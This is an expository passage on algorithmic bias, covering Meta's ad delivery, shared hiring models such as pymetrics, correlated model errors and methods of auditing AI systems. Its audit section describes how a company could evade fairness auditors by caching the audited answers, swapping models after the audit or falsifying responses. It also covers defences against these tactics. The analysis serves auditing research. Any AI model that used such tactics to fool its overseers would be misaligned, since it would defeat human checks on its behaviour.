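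Across all 36 comparisons, Meta's Variance Reduction System (VRS) reduced the number of people an advert reached by 9.8% on average and raised the cost of reaching each person by 12%. In four of the six comparisons for the hair-care advert, both groups saw it less. Imana and colleagues then split a $20 budget equally among four campaigns, for Black women, Black men, white women and white men. For the same money, this usually reached more people in each group than VRS did. Most advertisers don't know their audience's race, but Meta could split the budget for them using the estimates of race it already makes.

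### The French decision on job adverts

Meta launched VRS in the United States, but the problem also occurs elsewhere. On 10 October 2025, France's rights defender, an independent watchdog, found that Facebook's system treated users differently by sex when delivering job adverts, and called this indirect discrimination. Meta rejected the ruling (Reuters, *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm*, 2025). The campaign group Global Witness and two French women's organisations had brought the complaint (Digital Watch, *Meta rejects French ruling over gender bias in Facebook job ads*).

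Kumararajah writes in *Facebook’s job ads ruling opens a new era of accountability* that adverts for mechanics had gone almost exclusively to men and adverts for preschool teachers mainly to women. Meta had three months to outline corrective measures. Like the 2019 comparison of lumber and cashier adverts, these comparisons don't rule out differences in qualifications, so Meta could object that more men than women have trained as mechanics. The 2021 results make it hard to believe that qualifications explain the whole difference, but paired adverts in France would be better evidence.

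### Does the system only reflect users' clicks?

The most common defence of skewed delivery is that the system only reflects what users click on. This defence makes a factual assumption, that differences in users' behaviour cause the skew, and a moral one, that skew caused this way is acceptable.

Ali and colleagues ran one advert for bodybuilding and one for cosmetics. From the start, before many users could have reacted, the bodybuilding advert went mostly to men and the cosmetics advert mostly to women. After six and a half hours, they swapped the adverts' pictures. Within an hour the audiences had largely swapped too, although men's and women's click rates had not changed significantly.

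The researchers also made pictures 98% transparent, so that users saw a white square while Facebook's software could still read the image. Among all US users, adverts with hidden pictures of stereotypically male interests reached an audience that was about 58% male, compared with 44% for stereotypically female interests. Users could not have been responding to pictures they couldn't see, so Facebook must have classified the images automatically and predicted who would be interested.

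These tests show that reactions to the advert itself did not cause the skew. They don't show where the predictions came from, and Facebook may have learned them from clicks on earlier adverts. Even then, clicks are not the whole explanation, because Ali and colleagues cite an experiment by Lambrecht and Tucker in which an advert for science and engineering careers reached more men than women, although women were more likely to click. A plausible reason is that adverts cost more to show to women.

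Meta could settle much of the factual question by showing job adverts to a random sample of users and comparing men's and women's click rates with its predictions. Outsiders can't do this reliably, because the platform chooses who sees their adverts, and the women it chooses may be unusually likely to click.

The moral premise is weak for jobs and housing even if every prediction is accurate. In the employer's auction above, 20 of the 1,000 men and 16 of the 1,000 women would click if they saw the advert. If the platform cannot tell who they are, an interested man has a 50% chance of seeing it and an interested woman has a 30% chance. She would click just as he would, but her chance is lower because fewer women than men are interested.

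A real platform also uses each person's history, so it would find some of these women, but it has little evidence that a woman is interested in such a job if she has never looked for one. Missing an advert for golf clubs hardly matters, but a woman who is not shown a job advert may lose the chance to apply, and she has no easy way to find out. She can buy a men's magazine to see the adverts aimed at men, but Facebook does not show her the job adverts it showed to men instead.

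## One model used by many employers: shared rejections

Several employers may screen a job applicant with the same software. This is algorithmic monoculture, in which many decision-makers rely on the same model or vendor. In an interview with Smith (2026), *Algorithmic Monoculture in Hiring*, the philosopher Kathleen Creel also applies the term to a weaker and more common form, in which different algorithms produce similar decisions because their developers built them in similar ways from similar data.

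The main worry is systemic rejection, where every employer a person applies to turns that person down. If k employers decide independently, and employer j rejects a share r_j of applicants, then

chance of rejection everywhere = r₁ × r₂ × … × r_k

If four employers each reject half of the same applicants, and their decisions are independent, all four will reject 0.5^4 = 6.25% of the applicants. If they all use one model with one cut-off, they will reject the same half, so 50% of the applicants will be rejected by every employer.

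This can happen even when the model treats every group alike. Suppose 500 people from each of two groups apply to all four employers, and each employer rejects half of each group. If the employers decide independently, all four reject about 31 people in each group, compared with 250 if they share a model. A fairness metric calculated for any one employer shows no gap between the groups in either case. But a person whom one employer misjudges can normally try another, and an employer using the same model will repeat the mistake.

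### The pymetrics study

In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) looked for these effects in 4,197,168 real applications. About 3.4 million people sent them to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. One vendor, pymetrics, screened them all. It is a specialist in hiring software, not a large technology company, and its models are classifiers trained on the results of games.

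Applicants play 12 or 16 short online games that measure traits such as risk-taking and processing speed. For each client, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish the game results of at least 50 current employees in the role from those of randomly chosen people in its database. The model scores each applicant from 0 to 1 and recommends those above 0.5, which is 58.2% of applicants on average. The study treats the others as rejected, which is reasonable when a position attracts 2,404 applications on average, but the researchers did not see the employers' final decisions.

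The analysis applied the four-fifths rule to each position separately, required statistical significance, and corrected for the large number of tests. Of the 772 positions with enough Black applicants to test, 82 (10.62%) showed adverse impact against them. Of the 883 positions tested for Asian applicants, 47 (5.32%) showed adverse impact. The 82 positions received 25.87% of all applications from Black people, and the 47 received 14.74% of those from Asian people. Only 4 of 877 positions showed adverse impact against white applicants, so chance is not a plausible explanation for the higher rates among Black and Asian applicants.

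The 25.87% is a share of applications, although Stanford University's *AI hiring tools show racial bias* gives it as a share of Black applicants. The share of Black applicants who applied to at least one such position is 30.70%. Not all these applications failed because of the disparity. If the models had recommended everyone at the rate of the most favoured group, another 11,513 applications from Black people (7.45% of their total) and another 29,320 from Asian people (3.75%) would have passed.

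About 60% of applicants did not state their race. Bommasani and colleagues expect this to make their totals too low, partly because the study excluded positions with fewer than 30 applicants whose race was known. The study also applies a US guideline to applicants from around the world. Of those who named a country, only about 35% named the United States. The results therefore show unequal recommendation rates, but not how many employers had a problem under US law.

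The cause is unknown. The models' inputs did not include names or race, and pymetrics tried to remove bias from each model. Sarah Bana, a co-author, guesses in the interview with Smith that behaviour in the games acts as a proxy for race. One game measures risk tolerance by having people pop balloons, and someone close to poverty may have learned to be more careful. The models are also trained on data from each employer's existing staff, who may not be diverse. Distribution shift could also be a cause, since a model that looked fair on pymetrics's own data could still treat groups unequally when a different mix of people applied.

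### How pooling hides adverse impact

An earlier analysis by pymetrics had pooled applications from all positions and found no gap large enough to fail the four-fifths rule. Bommasani and colleagues also found none when they pooled the applications. Across all positions, the models recommended 58.3% of white applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.90.

The table puts invented numbers on an example from Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026).

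| Position | White applicants recommended | Black applicants recommended | Lower rate / higher rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 600 of 1,000 (60%) | 0.83 |
| Finance | 600 of 1,000 (60%) | 450 of 1,000 (45%) | 0.75 |
| Both together | 1,100 of 2,000 (55%) | 1,050 of 2,000 (52.5%) | 0.95 |

The finance position fails the four-fifths rule, but the pooled figures pass easily. A Black applicant rejected for the finance job does not benefit when the warehouse model favors other Black applicants.

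Pooling can hide adverse impact even when every position has it. Suppose the warehouse model recommends 90% of white and 70% of Black applicants, and the finance model recommends 50% and 35%, so both models have adverse impact. If 80% of the Black applicants apply to the warehouse and 80% of the white applicants apply to finance, the pooled rates are 63% for Black applicants and 58% for white applicants. Black applicants have the higher pooled rate, despite being recommended less often for each job, because more of them applied to the warehouse, where the model recommends more applicants of both groups.

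Bana says the study found roughly the first pattern, in which opposite gaps cancel out. But so few positions showed adverse impact against white applicants that I would be surprised if cancelling explained most of the result.

Small gaps at many positions probably also diluted large gaps at others. Either way, an auditor has to test each position separately, although New York City's guidance on its audit law appears to pool them.

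### Rejected everywhere

Of the 35,712 people who applied to exactly four positions, 10% got no recommendation. Of the 522 who applied to ten, 4% (about 21 people) got none.

Bommasani and colleagues estimated how often applicants would be rejected from every position by chance, keeping each position's real rejection rate but assuming that the decisions were independent. The observed rate was higher for every number of applications. At the average rejection rate of 41.8%, independent decisions would reject roughly 3.1% of people who applied to four positions from all four (0.418^4), and roughly 0.02% of people who applied to ten from all ten (0.418^10). People who apply to ten positions may choose harder ones, but each position would have to reject about 72% of applicants for independent decisions to produce the observed 4%.

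Some of the overlap in rejections comes from reusing models and game results. Different companies shared 42 of the models, so someone who applied to two companies using the same model could get the same score twice. Few applicants did this. More often, different models scored the same game results, which pymetrics stores and reuses for up to 330 days.

But rejections by separate employers wouldn't be independent, because the employers would also agree about weak applicants. Suppose half of all applicants are strong and half are weak, and each employer rejects 20% of the strong ones and 80% of the weak ones. Each employer rejects 50% overall, yet four employers deciding separately would all reject (0.2^4 + 0.8^4) / 2 = 20.6% of people, over three times the 6.25% expected if rejections were independent. Bommasani and colleagues had no measure of applicants' quality, so they can't say how much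 of the excess comes from agreement about weak applicants.

The paper compares its results with the résumé experiment by Kline, Rose and Walters, in which rejections across employers closely matched the independent baseline. This comparison provides weaker support than it appears to, because those researchers designed their invented résumés to be equally appealing, so there were no weak applicants for employers to agree on. A better comparison would follow real people across employers that use different vendors.

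The study also ran 495 pymetrics models on 939 randomly chosen applicants, and even the least successful applicant passed 52. In a more realistic version, each person applied only to models that shared applicants with the ones they had actually faced. Bringing systemic rejection below 0.1% then took 25 applications, compared with 10 if the models' decisions had been independent. For some people, the shared vendor meant a much longer search rather than a permanent ban, though passing a model only gets an applicant as far as a human recruiter.

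### Shared errors in large developers' models

We need separate evidence to tell whether models from Google, Microsoft or OpenAI also fail the same people. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) used the HAPI collection of commercial API predictions to count how often three competing services all got the same input wrong. For three of the paper's eleven datasets, the table compares the observed rate of shared errors with the rate expected if errors were independent, which is the product of the three services' error rates.

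| Task (dataset) | Error rates of the three services | All wrong, if independent | All wrong, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken digits (DIGIT) | 21.7%, 25.9%, 47.2% | 2.7% | 12.9% |
| Emotion in faces (RAFDB) | 28.3%, 34.3%, 38.8% | 3.8% | 15.2% |
| Sentiment of text (SHOP) | 7.8%, 9.5%, 12.2% | 0.1% | 3.9% |

Some of this agreement must come from difficult inputs, since a muffled recording can cause systems that have nothing in common to fail. Toups and colleagues reply that people had no trouble labelling a sample of the faces that every service got wrong. These faces were therefore readable, but they could still have been harder than average.

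Updates did little to help the people whom every service failed. These cases made up 27% of the errors that an improving service could have corrected, but only 10% of the errors it did correct.

Language models share errors too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random choice among the wrong answers. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, which explains part of the gap. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

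Kim and colleagues also had 20 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Amazon and Mistral rate 60 résumés for 30 jobs. They then simulated employers that all advertised the same job and each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If every employer used the same model, 75% of applicants would get no interview anywhere. If 20 employers ranked applicants independently, the figure would be 0.75^20, or 0.3%. When 20 employers used a mixture of models, about 20% of applicants got no interview. The mixture removed most of the shared rejection but left far more than independent rankings would. Some of those applicants were probably unsuited to the job, and rejecting them would be correct.

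Asking several models for a second opinion may add little. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* is a study of forecasting, not hiring, but it measures how much models' mistakes overlap. On 568 questions, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. It cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, taken from earlier research. If n forecasters have equally large errors with correlation ρ, averaging their answers leaves this share of the error variance:

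ρ + (1 − ρ) / n

With three forecasters, 85% of the variance remains at a correlation of 0.77, but only 47% at 0.2.

Some evidence points against shared rejections. In the audit of interview ratings described earlier, two OpenAI models consistently gave opposite verdicts on the same answers. Privacy International's *Humanless Resources?* found that recruitment software scored identical CVs differently on different attempts, so an applicant rejected by one employer might pass at another that uses the same tool, though only by luck. These are all tests or simulations, and the pymetrics data remain the best evidence from real applications.

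### Is a shared model worse than the alternative?

Human recruiters also share biases. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022), which set out the theory behind the pymetrics study, acknowledges that hiring managers often agreed before employers used algorithms. Toups and colleagues found that dermatologists' diagnoses were more uniform than those of the models they tested, so replacing people with software does not always increase shared failure. Unlike the doctors' diagnoses, however, the models' were more uniform on darker skin than on lighter skin.

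*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) raises a more basic objection. If 100 people compete for 90 jobs, ten end up without one, whether the employers use one model or ninety. Employers that share a model need not all reject the same person, because each time one hires its top candidate, everyone below moves up the list. This is a good reason not to treat systemic rejection rates as unemployment rates. The objection applies less well to a fixed cut-off like pymetrics's, where an applicant below 0.5 stays below it however many others find jobs. A shared model can also change who is left without a job, even if the number stays the same.

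A shared model may also shut out fewer qualified people than separate models if it is more accurate. Suppose a shared model wrongly rejects 10% of qualified people, while separate models each wrongly reject 40%, independently. If each person applies to two employers, the shared model shuts out 10% of qualified people and the separate models shut out 16%. With four applications, the shared model still shuts out 10%, but the separate models shut out only 2.6%. Separate models therefore help people who can send many applications, and Hedden and Raghavan point out that these people tend to be wealthier. In Kim and colleagues' simulated market, applying to 30 jobs instead of one roughly doubled a person's chance of being hired when employers shared a model, but multiplied it by seven when employers chose at random.

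Employers face a trade-off between accuracy and variety. Hedden and Raghavan describe a 2021 result by Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan in which two firms each do best by adopting a more accurate shared algorithm, but together can hire worse people than if each had kept its own. With a shared algorithm, the second firm learns nothing that the first did not know. In Kim and colleagues' simulation, however, employers did best with the newest models, which were the most accurate but made more similar errors than a random selection of models. Combining many models into one score could in principle give employers both accuracy and variety, but Hedden and Raghavan doubt that this is practical, and correlated errors would reduce the gain.

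A shared model should be easier to fix, because one correction reaches every employer at once. It is also easier to study. Bommasani and colleagues could follow applicants across 156 employers only because one vendor held all the records. But a fault spreads just as widely, as Creel warns in Lichtenberg (2026), *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’*, and someone has to notice it before it can be fixed. The pooled analysis, for example, missed the disparities at pymetrics. Bana advises employers to let a random sample of applicants past the screen and see how they do. This would also show whether the people a model keeps rejecting could have done the job.

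## What an outside test can prove, and how a company can defeat it

Most outside testers have only black-box access, without the company records that Bommasani and colleagues could study. What they can prove depends on how many inputs they send and whether the company gives other users the same answers.

### What each level of access shows

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four kinds of access, one of which can accompany any of the others.

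| Access | What the tester gets | What the tester can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Answers to chosen inputs | Selection rates, error rates and flip rates |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probability of each answer | Preferences too weak to change the answer |
| White-box | The weights, with freedom to inspect and retrain the model | Hidden failures, and what the model represents internally |
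| Outside-the-box | Code, documents, training data and internal test results | Where a fault came from and what the developer knew about it |

Suppose a model evaluates the same résumé under two names and assigns "yes" a probability of 99% for one and 60% for the other. A tester who always receives the most probable answer sees no difference. If the tester also receives the probabilities, they can see that a slightly weaker résumé might get a yes under only one name.

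A tester who has a model's weights can calculate which small change to an input would change the answer most, instead of trying changes blindly. Attackers who didn't have the weights of GPT-4 or Claude 2 developed some of the most effective attacks on them by using this method on open models and then trying the results on the closed ones.

Casper and colleagues also describe a test for whether a chatbot panders to its users' politics. If a classifier cannot tell from the model's internal activity whether a user is conservative or liberal, the model probably isn't adjusting its answers to the user's politics. But a model's activity will nearly always contain some trace of a statement it has just read, and that trace alone doesn't show that the model uses it. Karvonen and Marks had stronger evidence on hiring, because they altered the activity linked to race and sex and saw the decisions change.

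Documents can reveal choices that would be hard to infer from a system's answers. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, give the example of Facebook's news feed, which from around 2017 weighted an emoji reaction five times as heavily as a "like". The company's data scientists found that posts drawing angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, and the public learned of this from a whistleblower in 2021. An auditor who had seen the formula could have asked about it years earlier. But documents can't establish how a particular model behaves, because D'Amour and colleagues got 50 different models from the same data and code.

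A company can give auditors deeper access without handing over its weights. Casper and colleagues suggest that auditors run their tests on the company's servers through a restricted interface, or work on its premises, as international inspectors do at nuclear plants.

### Are the answers enough?

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access is too weak for a rigorous audit. Testers can find failures with a finite number of queries, but they can't prove that there are none. If a model fails on one input in 10,000, a tester who sends 1,000 random inputs has about a 90% chance of missing the failure. Testers also can't tell from the answers which part of a system produced them, so they can't distinguish a well-behaved model from a badly behaved one behind a good filter. The answers also give little help in repairing a fault.

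Cen and Alur agree that black-box access has blind spots, but argue that it can be enough for some legal questions. New York City's law on automated hiring tools requires an audit of disparate impact, which the auditor measures from selection rates. Given a suitable set of applicants, the auditor can estimate those rates from the tool's answers. Access to the weights would add little, because the auditor would still have to run the model on applicants to find the rates. An earlier version of the paper, *AI Auditing and the Access Question*, went further and called black-box access "often sufficient".

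These positions conflict less than they seem to, because Casper and colleagues are mostly concerned with rare or hidden failures, which a sample can easily miss. A sample measures a selection rate well because the rate is an average. Where a developer's intentions matter legally, the arguments in both papers would support examining documents too.

Cen and Alur's case is weakest where they state that black-box results are "guaranteed to be faithful to how the AI system would behave in practice", because a company can make its software behave differently for an auditor. They contrast AI systems with human recruiters, who can behave differently when someone is watching, but they also list manipulation as a problem for future work.

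### How many queries a comparison needs

Even with an honest company, a small test can miss a real gap. To compare selection rates p₁ and p₂, an auditor needs about this many independent queries per group:

n = (z_α + z_β)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here z_α sets the risk of a false alarm and is 1.96 for the usual 5% level. The constant z_β sets the power, or the chance of detecting a real gap, and is 0.84 for 80% power.

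For rates of 50% and 45%, the bracket is 0.25 + 0.2475 = 0.4975, and dividing by 0.05² gives 199. Multiplying by (1.96 + 0.84)², or about 7.85, gives roughly 1,560 queries per group. Detecting a smaller gap takes many more queries, because the formula divides by the square of the gap.

| Selection rates | Queries per group |
|---|---|
| 50% and 40% | 385 |
| 50% and 45% | 1,560 |
| 50% and 49% | 39,200 |

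An audit needs more queries as the number of subgroups grows. Two sexes and six racial groups make 12 subgroups, which need about 18,700 queries at 1,560 each. The 12 subgroups form 66 possible pairs, so some pairs will probably look different by chance. If the auditor divides the 5% risk of a false alarm among the 66 comparisons, z_α rises to 3.37, and the test needs about 3,530 queries per subgroup, or 42,300 in all.

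An auditor who relies on real applications can't create more of them. If a subgroup makes up 2% of applicants, the auditor needs records of 78,000 people to find 1,560 from that subgroup. A tester with API access can write new applications, but they have to be varied and realistic. Sending one résumé a thousand times measures only how the model treats that résumé.

The test needs far fewer résumés if they are sent in pairs that differ only in the name. If 10% of the pairs get different answers, about 310 pairs are enough to detect a 5-point gap with the same power. The test then measures only the effect of the name.

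The conclusion an auditor can draw from a small test also depends on who has the burden of proof. Cen and Alur point out that New York's rules require enough data to be "statistically significant" but don't specify which hypothesis the auditor should test. Suppose an employer supplies records of 100 men and 100 women, with selection rates of 50% and 45%. The 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from 9 points in favour of women to 19 points in favour of men.

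If the law presumes that the tool is fair, the employer passes, although a test this small would detect a true 5-point gap only about 11% of the time. If the employer must instead show that the gap is below 5 points, it fails on the same data. Placing the burden of proof on the employer therefore gives it a reason to supply more data rather than less.

### One model for the auditor and another for the public

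More data won't help if the company changes the model after the audit. Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculated how much unfairness a company could add in this way. In their setting, the company shows a compliant model, and the auditor records its answers to a limited set of inputs. The company may then deploy any model that gives the same answers to those inputs, whatever it does with the rest. The gap in selection rates can then grow by at least

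(N − B) / s_max

N is the number of decisions the company could reverse to widen the gap. These are the rejections in the group it wants to favour and the acceptances in the other group. B is the number of inputs the auditor checks, and s_max is the size of the larger group. If B is greater than N, the bound is zero.

Suppose two groups have 1,000 people each and the company accepts half of each group, so the gap at the audit is zero. The company could reverse 500 rejections in the first group and 500 acceptances in the second, so N is 1,000. If the auditor checks 200 inputs, the bound is (1,000 − 200) / 1,000 = 0.8. If those inputs are 100 of the first group's rejections and 100 of the second group's acceptances, the company can keep those decisions and reverse the other 800. It then accepts 90% of the first group and 10% of the second, and its answers still match the audit record.

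This calculation favors the auditor by assuming they know in advance which decisions the company wants to reverse. An auditor who chose 200 people at random would protect only about 100 of those decisions, and the company could add 0.9 to the gap between the groups' acceptance rates. In a larger population, an audit of this size hardly limits the company. With a million people in each group and half of them accepted, the company could still add 0.9998 even if the auditor chose all 200 inputs well.

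The result depends on strong assumptions, including that the company can build a model flexible enough to match every audited answer and still differ everywhere else. When Verma and colleagues tried this with real models, the gaps they could add were far below the bound. On the COMPAS data, once the auditor had checked about 50 people, a simple statistical model could change its other answers very little.

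A company could pass an outside test and still treat other people unfairly, because it doesn't have to fit everything into one model. It could store the audited inputs and answers in a table, return the stored answer whenever one of those inputs arrives, and use an unfair model for everyone else. This needs only a few lines of code if the company knows which inputs came from the auditor.

The theorem also assumes that nobody checks again. Ten new inputs per group would probably expose a model that accepted 90% of one group and 10% of the other. A company would have little reason to deploy such a model anyway. More realistically, a company might find a fairness correction costly and quietly remove it after the audit, which might add a gap of 5 points rather than 80.

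### False answers during the audit

A company can also keep its unfair model and falsify the answers it sends to the auditor. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, show how few false answers this takes. If the auditor tolerates a certain gap, the company must change at least

m = (true gap − tolerated gap) × size of the smaller group in the audit

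answers, rounded up. In an audit with 200 people per group, a company with a 15-point gap and a tolerance of 5 points has to change 20 of its 400 answers. Hiding 1 point takes only two, though an audit of this size couldn't distinguish so small a gap from chance.

The auditor can plant inputs for which it already knows the system's normal answer, perhaps because it has asked through the public service. Godinot and colleagues call these canaries. If the company changes m of n answers, the auditor has k canaries, and q is the chance that the company fails to recognise a canary, then

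chance of detection = 1 − (1 − q × m / n)^k

With 20 changed answers out of 400 and q = 1, the chance of catching the company is 64% with 20 canaries and 95% with 60. If the company recognises every canary, q is 0 and the method fails.

Godinot and colleagues therefore propose hiding the audit inputs inside a larger set. The company must answer the whole set and commit to its answers. An encryption technique called private information retrieval then lets the auditor read the answers it wants without revealing which ones. A company that wants to hide a gap must falsify substantially more answers, because it doesn't know which ones the auditor will read. The auditor still needs some answers that it can check independently, and the method does not stop the company from changing its model after the audit.

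### Private knowledge of the right answers

An auditor who has correct labels can check accuracy as well as fairness. Falsified answers are often wrong, so a company that hides a large fairness gap may look suspiciously inaccurate. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) studies how much this protects an audit.

Researchers have proved that an outside fairness audit can't work if the company knows what the auditor expects. As long as some set of answers would look both fair and plausible, the company can find and submit it. An audit that uses a public benchmark is therefore always open to manipulation.

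Keeping the labels private helps, but it does not always stop a company from hiding a gap. In experiments with photographs of celebrities and US census records, companies could hide gaps of 10 to 20 percentage points. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues then set a limit on errors and increased the audit to as many as 5,000 inputs. For the task of telling whether someone was smiling, the gap a company could hide shrank to zero. In the other three cases, which included predicting whether a person had a job, a company could still hide some of the gap at every audit size.

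How much of a gap between groups a company can hide depends on how predictable the right answer is. Suppose the auditor tolerates errors on 18% of inputs, because the best available models do no better, and the company's model is wrong on 15%. In an audit of 1,000 people from each of two groups, the company can make 60 additional errors without exceeding the limit. If it makes them all in one group, it hides 6 points of the gap. A company can hide little this way in face matching but a lot in hiring, where the right answers are mostly unknown.

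### Audits by several parties

A single auditor may not have 1,560 suitable inputs for every group. Several hospitals, employers or charities might have enough between them, but often they can't share patients' records or job applications. In *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing*, Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues (2026) propose that each auditor share only how many people it tested from each group and how many of them got a positive answer. Adding up these counts gives the overall gap between groups.

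An audit that combines reports from several auditors is vulnerable to dishonest ones. In one test, a language model labelled 21% of comments about Christians and 44% of comments about Muslims as toxic. When 20 honest auditors each reported once, two dishonest auditors who invented their counts could make this 23-point gap appear smaller than the audit's 5-point tolerance.

Biswas and colleagues' remedy is to collect the counts over many rounds, with the same number of queries from each auditor in each round. If an auditor's new counts differ from its own earlier ones by S standard deviations, the new counts get a weight of (1 + S)⁻². The rule compares each auditor with its own past because honest auditors who test different populations will disagree with one another. With up to 19 dishonest auditors among 39, the share of runs in which an unfair model passed as fair fell from 97% to 3%. The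 audit was hardest to protect when the model's gap was just above the tolerance.

But the rule detects changes in an auditor's counts, and the dishonest auditors in these experiments kept adjusting theirs. If a dishonest auditor repeated the same invented figures from the start, its weight would approach 1. Honest counts vary by chance, and a change of 1.3 standard deviations cuts an auditor's weight to 0.19, so the rule could give a dishonest auditor more weight than an honest one. The method also assumes that the company answers audit queries like any others, so it does not protect against a dishonest company.

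### Testing again without notice

The auditor's simplest defence is to test the system again later as an ordinary customer. The auditor should send new inputs as well as old ones, because a company that had stored its answers to the old test would pass a repeat of it. The number of queries needed depends on the gap the second test has to detect. A drastic change would show up within a few dozen queries, while a 5-point gap again takes about 1,560 per group.

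The auditor also has to look like a customer, because a company can easily recognise hundreds of near-identical résumés with different names sent from one account in an hour. A tool sold only to employers may have no public version to test, so the auditor would need an employer's help. Even a clear difference between the two tests does not prove deception, because companies also update their models for ordinary reasons.

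### Cryptographic proof

Cryptography can guard against a company switching models after the test. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) explains the method with an insurer that wants to keep its model secret. The insurer first publishes a commitment, a short code that reveals nothing about the model and can't later be matched to a different one. It then gives the auditor a zero-knowledge proof, which shows, without revealing the weights, that the committed model passes the test. Each customer later receives a proof that the decision on their claim came from the same model.

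If every decision carries such a proof, the company can no longer show one model and use another. It can still cheat before the commitment if it knows the test data. Luck and colleagues created training data that made a model pass the audit with more than 99% accuracy but score less than 30% on new data of the same kind. Every proof would be valid, because the audited and deployed models are the same.

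They examined nine published schemes and found six at least partly vulnerable, three of them only if the audit uses public data. They propose requiring the company to commit to its model before the auditor draws fresh test data, and barring the auditor from reusing test data the company has seen. The sample sizes above then apply.

*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZkAudit, in which a developer commits to its training data and weights and proves that the weights were trained on that data, so that auditors can later ask questions about either. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) explains how a bank could prove that its credit scores came from an approved model.

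These methods need the company's cooperation and can require a lot of computing. In 2025 Garcia Bourrée and colleagues described them as yet to be adopted. A proof also covers only what it states. If it covers the model but not the cut-off an employer applies to the scores, the employer can change who gets an interview without invalidating the proof.

### Has a company done this?

The closest documented case involves Meta's Ad Library, a public tool for searching the adverts on its platforms. According to a 2025 Reuters report cited by Godinot and colleagues, Meta tracked the keywords and celebrity names that Japanese regulators used to look for scam adverts, repeatedly ran the same searches, and deleted what it found. The deletions removed real scams but also made the regulators' searches a poor guide to how many remained.

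Other cases may not have involved any intention to deceive. Facebook changed its recommendation algorithm without notice during a 2020 study of political polarisation, and it gave researchers in another project data that turned out to contain errors.

In none of these cases did a company falsify a model's answers to pass a fairness audit, or swap the model afterwards. The theorems and experiments show only that a company could do so. The lack of known cases is weak evidence that it doesn't happen, since an auditor who tests once and relies on the company's answers couldn't detect it. In the Japanese case, though, a large company did tailor what regulators saw once it knew what they were looking for. Auditors often give companies that knowledge, because regulators usually have to announce an audit in advance, as Garcia Bourrée and colleagues note.

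## Who audits, and whether companies respond

An auditor needs enough access to a system to find its faults and the freedom to report them, and few have both. A company's own staff can see almost everything but answer to its managers. Researchers and journalists are free to publish, but they usually see only a model's outputs. Firms that the company hires fall somewhere in between, and their access and freedom to publish depend on the contract.

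| Auditor | Usual access | Who pays | Who decides what to publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal team | Code, data, staff and unreleased models | The company | The company |
| Hired firm | Whatever the contract allows | Usually the company | Often the company, through a nondisclosure agreement |
| Outsider | Outputs of released products | Universities, charities or newspapers | The auditor |

### Internal teams

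Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020), in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, set out a detailed process for internal audits. Most of them worked at Google. They argue that outsiders usually test a product after release, when it may already have harmed people, whereas an internal team can recommend changes beforehand. One of their examples is an imaginary photo booth that takes a picture when the customer smiles. The audit has five stages:

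1. **Scoping.** The auditors establish what the product is for, whom it could harm and which of the company's principles apply.
2. **Mapping.** They record who built each part, interview the engineers and start a list of possible failures, a method borrowed from aerospace. The booth might not recognise the smiles of some autistic customers, for instance.
3. **Artifact collection.** They gather the documents, including a description of the training data and a "model card", which gives the model's intended uses and its performance for different groups. In the example, 77.8% of the people in the training photographs are 45 or younger.
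4. **Testing.** They try to trigger the failures on their list, then rate each risk by its likelihood and severity.
5. **Reflection.** They compare the results with the company's principles and agree on a plan with the engineers. For the booth, this could mean retraining the model on more varied faces and leaving the smile trigger off unless the customer turns it on.

In a second example, a client wants a tool that screens families for child abuse. The same process might lead the auditors to advise the company to cancel the project, because a false alarm could separate a family and a missed case could result in a child's death.

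The main weakness is that auditors test the product against the company's own principles, and Raji and colleagues don't specify how close two groups' error rates must be. If the company only promises to avoid "unfair bias", a team could complete all five stages and still approve a product with a 10-point gap in error rates. Both examples are invented, so they aren't evidence that such audits reduce errors in practice.

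Internal testing can catch bias without the public learning of it. According to Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination*, Amazon found that its résumé-screening tool was biased against women and eventually shut it down, but did not disclose this. A Reuters reporter uncovered the story a few years later. The shutdown helped Amazon's applicants, but other companies building similar tools could not learn from the mistake.

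### Google's dispute with Timnit Gebru

Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who helped write the Google framework, jointly led the company's AI ethics team. Both had left by the end of February 2021, after a dispute over another paper, *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. It warned that large language models consume a lot of energy and learn from collections of text too big to check for bias. MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020) points out that Google used one such model, BERT, in its search engine.

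Gebru gave her account in an email to colleagues, which appears in Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google*. She had told Google's public-relations and policy staff about the paper before writing it, and had sent it to more than 30 researchers for comment. Two months later, she had received no feedback from the policy staff when a senior manager called a meeting at a few hours' notice and ordered her to retract the paper. Her own manager could read her the criticisms from a confidential document, but she was not allowed to know who wrote them.

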